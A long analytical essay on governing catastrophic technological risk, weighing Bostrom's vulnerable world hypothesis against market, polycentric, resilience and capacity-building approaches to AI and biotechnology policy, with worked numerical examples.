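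### What needs policing and what needs global governance

Domestic surveillance does not stop a government that wants to strike first. Bostrom notes that it may make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. His "safe first strike" scenario calls for a global authority that can forbid all states to use the weapon and inspect them as closely as necessary. His "worse global warming" scenario also requires such an authority, to stop states from leaving the cost of cutting emissions to others. It does not require surveillance tags, because emissions build up slowly and governments can penalize polluters afterwards.

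Some dangers require both global authority and preventive policing. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it did so to respect a constitutional right to privacy.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Needed | Also needed if some states will not police well enough |
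| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Little help, and possibly harmful | Needed |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Needed only where the harmful acts are hard to observe | Needed where states would leave the effort to others |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | Little help | Not enough alone, but could stop rivals from overtaking a cautious developer |

The last row follows from Bostrom's definition. In a type 0 case, even well-coordinated people would go ahead, so the remedy has to be better research into the danger. Coordination helps only by securing time for that research.

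Bostrom writes that effective global governance makes the solution to "safe first strike" "trivial". This is true only because he defines such governance as the ability to reliably solve the gravest coordination problems. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that governments often have the power to solve a problem but use that power to make things worse, as when they subsidize fossil fuels. The table therefore shows which powers would be needed, but not whether any government would use them well.

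Bostrom also doubts that there would be time to build any of this after a definite threat appeared. A blogger might explain how to misuse a newly published laboratory result, leaving hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Agreements between states can take decades, and his main example is the limited success of nuclear disarmament. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would carry a risk of tyranny even if nobody intended to use it that way.

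### How little the paper claims

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He doesn't recommend the Panopticon. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, because he considers them well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen both kinds of power, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

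Critics have often taken Bostrom to make a broader claim. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that he calls universal surveillance necessary only where a single attacker could start a pandemic that killed billions. That is a fair reading of the disputed passage but slightly too generous to Bostrom's paper as a whole, since its summary says that a *general* capacity to deal with inventions of this type would require real-time worldwide surveillance.

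The argument supports only narrow powers. The police would need to be able to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and a global authority would need to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. The argument doesn't extend to policing drugs or harmonizing taxes. But Bostrom doesn't keep strictly to these limits when he discusses cost. He says the Panopticon would probably pay for itself through its use against ordinary crime, and a system that depends on those savings is no longer confined to preventing catastrophe.

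The argument also does not depend on whether the global authority is legitimate. One superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone would meet the requirement as well as a world federation would. As smaller first steps, Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories, stricter rules on who may buy biotechnology supplies, and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order so that nobody needs a private synthesis machine. These measures protect against only some of the dangers, but the case for them does not require the whole hypothesis to be true.

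### Whether the world is becoming more vulnerable

Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in November 2018, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were then saying that small groups could do more and more damage with tools such as guns, germs and computers. Hanson wrote that he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's claim that one person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small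 actors can do.

This is a good answer to people who say the danger is already rising, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns inventions that nobody has made yet. Nobody could have foreseen the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of explosives drawn in 1940. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

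A long run of safe draws is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems. If every possible share of black balls is treated as equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that n safe draws will be followed by n more at (n+1)/(2n+1), or about one half. A different starting assumption would give a different answer, and nobody knows which assumption is right. Nielsen accepts that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all the technologies people might ever reach.

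Hanson also fears that policy based on very unlikely disasters will be bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. Equally extreme scenarios can be used to argue against more government. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that a world government could decay or forbid anyone to settle space. He wanted people who look for new benefits of strong governance to look for new drawbacks as well. Bostrom doesn't do this in his paper, so it cannot settle whether the powers it describes would make the world safer overall.

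### Antidotes, markets and better surveillance

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but suspects there are alternatives to the Panopticon. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under present institutions. He held roughly this view for most of his life but now doubts it.

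Michael Nielsen mainly proposes making differential development profitable. Bostrom addresses the principle to researchers and funders who care about the long run, but Nielsen doesn't want safety to depend on altruism. Markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid for it. He suggests new financial instruments and taxes on harmful side effects, perhaps including an "AI danger tax". In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he returned to the problem and recommended work on "non-market safety", the kind that markets fail to provide. Taxes and subsidies could get more people working on vaccines and fewer on dangerous pathogens, but they would not stop someone who wants to cause a disaster and doesn't care what it costs.

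Defences that work no matter who attacks look more promising against such people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings, stocks of advanced protective equipment and systems for tracking new pathogens. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues more generally that if every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, people should draw many balls at once, because the antidote may then come up together with the danger.

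The gain from this is smaller than the essay implies. If an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote, people who draw one ball at a time will draw the black ball before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, they will still draw the black ball first 45 per cent of the time.

The essay's argument for speed is better. If a dangerous technology carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year until its antidote arrives, cutting the wait from twenty years to ten reduces the total risk from 33 per cent to 18 per cent. This assumes that faster research brings the antidote forward without making the danger spread faster. The assumption fails in an extension of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, where society gradually learns to make a technology safe but the harms are harder to mitigate once use is widespread, so going slowly gives it more time to learn. Speed therefore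 makes sense when a laboratory can produce the remedy, but the need for new laws and institutions is a reason for delay.

Nielsen also asks whether surveillance itself could be improved. He uses "provably beneficial surveillance" to mean a system with very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible, that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now. He is encouraged by how little effort has gone into this. Most existing systems developed with little outside oversight, and few divide the work among organizations with different motives. But he offers no design. His alternatives are a research programme, and Bostrom's argument about timing applies to them too.

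### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a paper in the PhilSci archive, the astronomer Milan Ćirković questions the assumption that inventions come as a surprise. He proposes mapping the space of possible technologies, much as strategy games show players a tree of inventions and what each one leads to. Researchers would work out what known physics allows, identify the dangerous branches and avoid developing them. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to the owner but is routine for a mechanic who knows how the parts fit together. He presents the mapping as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, not a criticism of them.

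Ćirković rejects the objection that such a map of future technology is impossible, because experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. But these examples also weaken his argument, because the map would depend on the same sort of expert judgement. A coarse map is more realistic. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that it is often easier to warn usefully of a whole class of threats than to work out in detail how an enemy would create one.

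Even a good map would have two drawbacks. It would show attackers where to look, which is Szilard's dilemma again. Nielsen thinks something similar has already happened with AI, where early warnings of danger seem to have inspired some founders of the leading companies. Enforcement would also still be needed to keep everyone away from the dangerous branches.

Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks produces many of its members. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the earth. A novel is not evidence of how common such people are, and if there are thousands of them, halving their number would remove less than a tenth of the risk. But Ćirković also suggests that heavy surveillance could radicalize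 people. If he is right, the Panopticon would enlarge the residual, which Bostrom's calculation treats as fixed.

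## The case for markets, civil society and dispersed adaptation

Dror and Bostrom mostly discuss the powers an authority would need to steer a phase jump. Other writers doubt that such an authority would know how to use those powers, though none of those cited here proposes doing without government. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central body can collect the knowledge people need to adjust to change. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people who share a resource often manage it well themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that when nobody can predict what a technology will do, governments should prepare to limit the damage instead of trying to stop it spreading.

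### Knowledge that no ministry can collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning, the direction of a whole economy by a single plan. Nobody has all the facts that would let a planner calculate the best use of every resource. One person knows of an idle machine, another of a ship about to sail half empty, and a third of a colleague whose skills the firm is wasting. Statistics can't convey this kind of knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be important.

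Hayek argued that people can adjust to events they know nothing about by watching prices. He gave the example of a sudden shortage of tin. To put numbers on it, suppose that a solder factory, a pewter workshop and a cannery each use 100 tonnes a year, and that a mine closes, leaving them a total of 60 tonnes short. The cannery would lose the least by using less tin, because it can coat its cans with lacquer instead. It would lose $5,000 for each tonne it gives up, after counting what it saves by not buying the tin.

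| User | Loss per tonne given up | Official cuts everyone by 20 tonnes | Price of tin rises by $5,000 a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder factory | $30,000 | $600,000 | Keeps buying |
| Pewter workshop | $10,000 | $200,000 | Keeps buying |
| Cannery | $5,000 | $100,000 | Gives up 60 tonnes, losing $300,000 |
| Total loss | | $900,000 | $300,000 |

When a tin mine closes and the price of tin rises, a cannery can switch to lacquer without knowing about the closure. An official could order the same switch, but would have to know what a tonne of tin was worth to each firm, and each firm has a reason to exaggerate.

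The price rise also makes the three firms pay $1.2 million more for the 240 tonnes they still buy, and that money goes to the owners of tin. If grain were scarce instead, the people who cut back most might be those most harmed by doing so. Prices can therefore direct a scarce good to its most profitable uses and still leave a government with much hardship to relieve.

In one respect, a phase jump strengthens Hayek's argument. He held that economic problems arise only because of change, so plans go out of date sooner when change is faster. If an industry collapses and 40,000 clerks lose their jobs, no ministry can know which of them would be good at running a clinic's front desk. The argument also counts against the sector-by-sector taxes in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but less against Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap.

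But prices do not reflect harms that nobody has yet suffered or expects to pay for. Tin became more expensive because somebody was already short of it. A laboratory that might make a lethal virus next year makes nothing scarcer today, and a firm that expects others to bear the harm mostly ignores it. Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, although he added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. Whether a virus could kill a billion people is a scientific question. His argument is therefore much weaker against controls on a few dangerous technologies than against a plan for the whole labour market.

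### Putting a price on future harm

The best reply on Hayek's behalf is that insurance can put a price on harm before it happens. The firm in the discussion of Dror's case has a product with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion accident. If the law made the firm insure against the full damage, the premium would be at least $500 million. A safer design that halved the risk would save the firm $250 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on the design, and no official would need to understand how it worked.

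A blog post by LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that insurers also act as private regulators, because they monitor their customers, look for cheap precautions and enforce safety standards. It adds that many conditions would have to be met for insurers to do this well for AI.

Some insurers are moving away from AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* discusses their attempts to get regulators' approval for broad exemptions. One reason for caution is that many AI losses could occur together. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 100 claims and will rarely get more than 130. If the losses all come from one AI model failing for every customer at once, the average loss is the same, but the insurer will typically pay nothing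 for decades and then go bankrupt owing $10 billion.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for catastrophic, correlated losses. The backstop would be modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits and pools the liability of American nuclear operators. The think tank also recommends that governments license independent organizations to verify how safe AI systems are, so that insurers can rely less on guesswork.

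*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* recommends compulsory cover for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, under which a firm pays even if it was careful. It also recommends larger punitive damages to deal with catastrophes that nobody can insure. In principle, courts could use these damages to charge a firm for the risk of a disaster that has not happened. Suppose a product has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion disaster and a 20 per cent chance of causing a minor accident. If a court added $2.5 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the firm would pay an extra $500 million on average, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. Insurers could cover $2.5 billion much more easily than $50 billion, if the law allowed it. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never occurred, so a public body would again need the knowledge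 that the market was supposed to supply.

### Many centres instead of one

Ostrom studied resources that many people use and nobody fully controls, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater. Suppose ten boats share a lake. An extra day's fishing earns a boat $100 but costs each of the ten boats $30 in future catches. Each boat gains $70 by going out, but if all ten go, each ends up $200 worse off.

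The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons and thought the only remedies were socialism or private ownership. Ostrom and colleagues (1999) pointed out in *Revisiting the Commons* that many scholars and policymakers used Hardin's argument to justify central government control of all such resources. They objected that his argument portrays users as trapped in a situation they cannot change.

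Ostrom reviewed the evidence against that picture in her Nobel lecture, published as *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). In laboratory experiments, participants drew money from a shared resource. Those who could talk to each other took less and earned more in total, although game theory predicts that talking will make no difference when nobody can enforce a promise. Large field studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world challenged the presumption that governments always protect resources better than the users do. The studies do not show that users always do better, and some groups have ruined the resources they shared.

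An excerpt from the lecture published in 2010 describes one of Ostrom's earliest cases, a groundwater basin on the Californian coast. Public and private water producers were pumping out too much, and seawater was seeping in. The producers negotiated limits on pumping, but used the courts to make the limits binding and a public district to raise money for refilling the basin.

Ostrom called such arrangements polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision overlap and none commands the rest. One advantage is that the centres can try different things. If any single authority has a 30 per cent chance of finding a workable rule, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of ten authorities working independently will find it, and the others can then copy it. This supports the UIA's complaint that Dror neglected social experiments, at least for problems such as retraining.

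The same arithmetic is discouraging when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If 100 jurisdictions each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping a lethal virus contained for a year, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. The others would suffer too, because the virus would spread beyond the jurisdiction that released it.

*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) lists five conditions that make cooperation easier to sustain. Villagers who share an irrigation canal often meet these conditions, while firms competing to develop a dangerous technology would meet few of them.

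| Condition | Villagers sharing a canal | Firms developing a dangerous technology |
|---|---|---|
| People can monitor use cheaply | Neighbours can see who opens a gate | Much of the work happens in private laboratories |
| Resources, users, technology and society change at a moderate rate | Canals and crops usually change slowly | In a phase jump, they change very fast |
| Users often meet and know each other | They are neighbours | Leaders of the main firms may, but not later imitators |
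| Users can exclude outsiders cheaply | Only people with land nearby can take water | Newcomers can copy published methods |
| Users support monitoring and enforcement | They all have a harvest to lose | Some would profit from weak enforcement |

A phase jump fails the second condition almost by definition. Dietz and colleagues wrote that local institutions have sustained resources for centuries but "often fail when rapid change occurs". In the example of the boats on the lake, if the owners catch one offender in five, a fine of just over $350 outweighs the $70 gain from an extra day. If the price of fish doubles, the gain doubles too, and the fine must exceed $700. The owners can raise it at their next meeting, but if prices or fishing methods change every few weeks, the rule will usually be out of date.

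A defender of Ostrom can reply that polycentric governance need not be small or local. Dietz and colleagues had large problems such as climate change in mind when they recommended layered and partly redundant institutions of several types, designed to learn from experiments. Scholars of international relations call a similar arrangement among states a regime complex. One layer could be a national or international body with binding rules on dangerous viruses, while towns and industries experimented with employment policy. This division of labour is sensible, but the body regulating viruses would need much the same powers that Dror and Bostrom describe.

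### Limiting the damage

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but they base their policy advice largely on uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore want governments to prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies prove wrong.

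They call the result resilience, which means preparing society to cope with harm. Their example is phishing, where criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A language model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a fraud from an advertisement, so restricting the model would hamper honest users without stopping fraud. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

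The opposite approach is nonproliferation, which uses export controls, licences or bans on openly downloadable models to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail because the technical knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building models keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. It would also leave more products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could expose them all. If the controls failed, a government that had relied on them would have few other defences.

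In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged this view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He argued that AI is not normal, because even its developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge, and that governments might have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that controls on nuclear weapons have been partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. They argued that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones.

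Kapoor and Narayanan also recall earlier attempts to restrict software. The American government imposed export controls on encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. When the first computer worms spread across the internet, the remedy was to test software automatically, repair it faster and pay people who reported flaws, rather than to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers brought down major websites in the meantime and that government action might have reduced the harm.

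*CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026), by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that AI agents had been breaking into organizations using common tools and weaknesses that were not new. But attackers could now work faster, more persistently and at low cost, often with cheap open models. This supports the claim that familiar defences still matter and that restrictions on AI do not fully keep it from attackers. Some of the organizations still lost services or control of their systems, so these defences help only if organizations put them in place and somebody repairs the flaws that are found.

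Narayanan and Kapoor do not always follow their own rule about uncertainty. They admit that some of the measures they favour, including releasing open models, would make a superintelligent AI harder to control. These measures fail their test because they could do serious harm if AI turned out not to be normal. They still recommend them "cautiously", provided that governments are ready to change course. That condition is reasonable for a subsidy or a licensing rule, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay applies to such irreversible steps.

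Resilience also requires that people survive each failure. The defence against computer worms improved because people could repair the damage from each attack and learn from it. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that resilience against biological attack begins earlier, with screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, and that several layers of defence are better than one. Four independent defences that each stopped 90 per cent of attacks would let through an average of 0.8 of the 8,000 attempts imagined earlier, while police who stopped 99.9 per cent would let through eight.

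That is ten times better, but it still leaves a 55 per cent chance that at least one attack succeeds. The defences also may not be independent, since someone who can make DNA at home avoids both the screening and any record of the order. This risk is too high for a virus that could kill billions. The two sides are nevertheless closer than their language suggests, because Bostrom also recommended tighter control of DNA synthesis as an early step. They disagree mainly about whether to restrict the AI as well.

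The case for resilience is stronger for social costs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that they meant resilience to address diffuse harms as well as potential catastrophes. Unemployment benefits and retraining are useful whether AI, trade or a recession destroyed the job, and governments can adjust them as they go.

### What others can do when government is slow

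*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), published by RAND in June, tries to work out what these ideas would mean in practice. It starts from the premise that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private firms do most of the advanced work and technology is moving faster than regulation. It draws on a literature review, interviews with practitioners in business and civil society, and five tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. These methods can show what informed people consider feasible, but not how much harm the measures would prevent.

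The researchers identified three roles for organizations outside government:

- **Managing risk inside firms.** Leading developers, cloud providers and companies using AI for high-risk purposes could set up separate risk teams and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Smaller users could start by making one executive responsible, listing their uses of AI and ensuring that a person can override it in important decisions.
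- **Rewarding safety through markets.** Large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry groups could include safety criteria in their contracts, investment checks and standards.
- **Supporting people through the change.** Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies could plan for job losses, pay for retraining and provide trustworthy information about AI.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) covers much of the second role, with insurance, auditing, procurement standards and disclosure as its main instruments. Disclosure matters because investors and customers can reward safety only if they can observe it. One of the paper's procurement case studies is the Apollo programme, where the demanding customer was NASA, a government agency.

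Customer pressure works best on firms that need customers who demand safety. A developer has reason to spend $20 million on safety if that keeps contracts worth $50 million in profit, even if no law requires it. A rival whose customers never ask about safety lacks that incentive, and if Dror's free-rider argument is right, some firms will seek out such customers. As with codes of ethics, this weakness matters most where a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

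Cibralic and colleagues present their findings as early. They consider only steps that are feasible under existing law and market conditions, and say that business and civil society can compensate for gaps in government action "in some cases". They also look for ways private efforts could inform or reinforce public policy, which assumes that some public policy will exist.

Voluntary measures will not necessarily work just because government is slow. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a three-round survey of 24 American experts, conducted in January and February 2025, on 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely in the near term, which left states and voluntary efforts as the more likely sources of progress. But they were not very hopeful about most of the options and became more sceptical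 with each round. *Load-Bearing*, by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, reported in December 2026 that American operators of critical infrastructure were adopting AI faster than anyone could protect against the risks.

*Beyond Regulation* (2026), a commentary from the small Institute for Sustainable Development, criticizes a RAND report with the same three roles for relying too much on voluntary action by the companies that use AI. It compares this to giving car buyers a blueprint for making their own seatbelts. It proposes instead making developers liable and having chip designers, cloud companies and leading laboratories deny computing power to anyone who rejects their safety standards. Such a coalition might be effective, but it would let established firms decide who may compete with them. Hayek described delegating planning to organized industries, which he equated with monopoly, as a halfway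 house between central planning and competition.

### How much government this still requires

Most of these instruments depend on the state. Compulsory insurance requires a law and a court to enforce it, and the Californian water producers needed a court and a public district. Dispersed adaptation mainly reduces how much governments have to know. A legislature can make firms liable for accidents without knowing how to prevent them, and can pay for retraining without choosing anybody's next job. This demands much less of governments than Dror does, and dealing with social costs this way requires neither a global authority nor exceptional leaders.

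Dispersed adaptation still requires a government that can pass laws, spend money sensibly and get its agencies to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in their reply to Thompson, which describes an American state weakened by vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over decades. By November 2026 they and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani had founded STABL, a research organization, to study how institutions can adapt to AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence and says that institutions need serious reform.

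A weak government may find it harder to build resilience than to prohibit a technology. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies by executive order, but protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and power stations takes legislation, money and years of work by many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a government that neglects this slower work may be forced into extraordinary measures later, when they will be more burdensome and less effective.

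## The case for building capacity now and using it when a crisis comes

A government that takes Kapoor and Narayanan's warning seriously still has to decide how much to do before a danger is clear. One answer is to impose few restrictions for now but spend heavily on the information, staff, legal powers and plans needed to act quickly later. People who hold this view agree with Dror that only governments can give orders that bind everyone, and with his critics that nobody yet knows which orders to give.

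Two works apply the idea to AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), both at LawAI, write mainly about national governments in *Radical Optionality* and want the capacity in place whether or not there is a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that states will reach binding international agreement without a disaster. They want states to have drafts, experts and channels of communication ready in case a disaster happens.

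### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will cause a transition at least as important as the arrival of farming or industry, which would be a phase jump. They also assume that nobody knows what such AI could do or how best to govern it, that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

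They leave the first assumption for others to defend. To support the third, they point out that almost no one would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. The fourth matters most to their conclusion, because a government that could hire experts and write sound rules within weeks of seeing a danger would gain little by preparing.

Their case against strict rules now is largely that such rules soon go out of date. In 1992 Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act. The personal computer made the law obsolete almost immediately. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered only AI models costing over $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base apparently cost less than $6 million. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, describes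 the drafters of the EU's AI Act repeatedly targeting the technical methods of the day and then finding that the field had moved on. Correcting an outdated statute is also slow, as Congress passes few laws and enacted only 27 in 2023.

Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would help governments gather information. Developers would have to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information, such as internal test results, to an agency in confidence. Auditors would check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Employees who told the government about a serious danger would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. Winter and Bullock think this would burden companies very little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months.

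Governments would also need people who could understand the reports. Winter and Bullock want more money and a firm legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body that tests leading models. Bullock (2026) noted in July that the center's British counterpart receives ten times as much funding, although Britain's economy is much smaller. Other proposals include a "reserve corps" of industry experts who could advise in an emergency, and government security standards to help companies protect their models from theft.

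To keep rules flexible, a legislature could pass a law that takes effect only if a stated condition is met, such as a model being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It could also let an agency update technical definitions. Winter and Bullock oppose barring US states from regulating AI before there are federal rules to replace theirs. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill.

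They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They fear that a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Under their proposals, the government would be well informed and well staffed but might still need the legislature's permission to act in a crisis.

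### What the option is worth

In finance, an option is the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. People pay for options they probably won't need because they would gain a great deal if they did need them. A government does something similar when it builds the capacity to regulate.

Suppose a new technology has a 50 per cent chance of failing, a 40 per cent chance of being useful and harmless, and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is useful and harmless, strict rules would prevent benefits worth $300 billion. If it is dangerous, they would cut the damage from $2,000 billion to $500 billion. Preparing costs $5 billion, and an unprepared government could not act in time.

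| Policy (costs in $ billion) | Comes to nothing (50%) | Harmless (40%) | Dangerous (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Impose strict rules now | 0 | 300 | 500 | 170 |
| Prepare, and regulate only if it is dangerous | 5 | 5 | 505 | 55 |

Preparing saves $145 billion on average compared with doing nothing, even though nine times out of ten the government never uses the capacity it paid for.

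This assumes that a prepared government makes no mistakes. Let r be the chance that it acts in time if the technology is dangerous, and x the chance that it imposes strict rules if the technology is harmless. The expected cost of preparing is then 205 − 150r + 120x billion dollars. If the government has a 50 per cent chance of acting in time and never overreacts, the expected cost is $130 billion, which is less than either alternative. If its chance of acting in time is below 23 per cent, strict rules now would cost less, even if it never overreacts. They would also cost less if it had a 50 per cent chance of acting in time but imposed needless rules in more than a third of harmless cases. The value of preparing therefore depends heavily on the government's judgement, which money can only partly improve.

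Winter and Bullock make a much stronger claim about cost, that keeping options open is worth "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 456*). They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of helping with an invention this important would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion programme, that is true only if success would be worth $20 trillion, or about a sixth of a year's world output. A single hiring scheme may well be worth less. But the programme would break even if success were worth only $20 billion, so the advice to spend freely does not depend on the thousandfold claim.

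A more serious difficulty is that a measure with a small chance of doing great good may also have a small chance of doing great harm. If the two are equally likely and equally large, they cancel out and only the cost remains. Winter and Bullock allow for this by telling governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, but somebody still has to identify them.

They also consider the objection that regulators who have a tool will start to see reasons to use it, which in the example means seeing a high value of x. They reply that reporting rules and hiring schemes are not easily abused, and that elected bodies can supervise the agencies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, agrees with all their recommendations but is less sure of this reply. He warns that a sufficiently motivated government can turn an authority into something much more forceful than its drafters intended.

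Capacity can also disappear before anyone needs it. The Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect because the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that it was part of. The $5 billion in the example is therefore more like a recurring expense than a one-time payment, and any new government can stop the spending.

### Waiting for a crisis

Internationally, Winter and Bullock mostly want allies to share information. Diplomacy has achieved little beyond that, which Wilkinson and colleagues blame more on conflicting interests than on a lack of foresight. The American government sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. Countries such as Britain are more eager to obtain the technology than to restrain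 it. The UN's need for consensus also tends to reduce agreements to what the least willing member will accept.

Regulators also have far less money than the companies they regulate. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. And governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard for them to agree on what the risks are or whether anyone is breaking the rules.

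Better summits would not change these interests, but a disaster might. Wilkinson and colleagues consider crises of three kinds:

- **Malicious use**, such as a small group using AI to engineer a pathogen.
- **Malfunction**, such as an autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target and starts a war.
- **Systemic failure**, such as a simultaneous breakdown at the main AI providers that disrupts banks, hospitals and food distribution.

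After a crisis, the harm of doing nothing is plain, and officials can temporarily get past people who would normally block them. The opportunity ends when public attention shifts to other issues and the old interests regroup.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, the field has respected experts, and suitable institutions already exist. They base these conditions mainly on three cases, so the conditions are better read as hypotheses than as established findings. If they are right, some of the worst crises would be less likely to produce lasting rules, because a pathogen's origin could be disputed or a weapon could devastate one great power and spare its rival.

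Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a crisis by drafting treaties with a fixed core and optional parts, and by agreeing on "red lines" that mark unacceptable risks. Public AI safety institutes would have a formal role in emergencies. Developers would build in ways to shut down their systems, and governments would set up hotlines, plan joint investigations and rehearse their response. Wilkinson and colleagues also want the domestic emergency powers that Winter and Bullock avoid. These powers would take effect automatically under conditions set in advance and let officials demand data and temporarily restrict a system's operation, subject to judicial limits.

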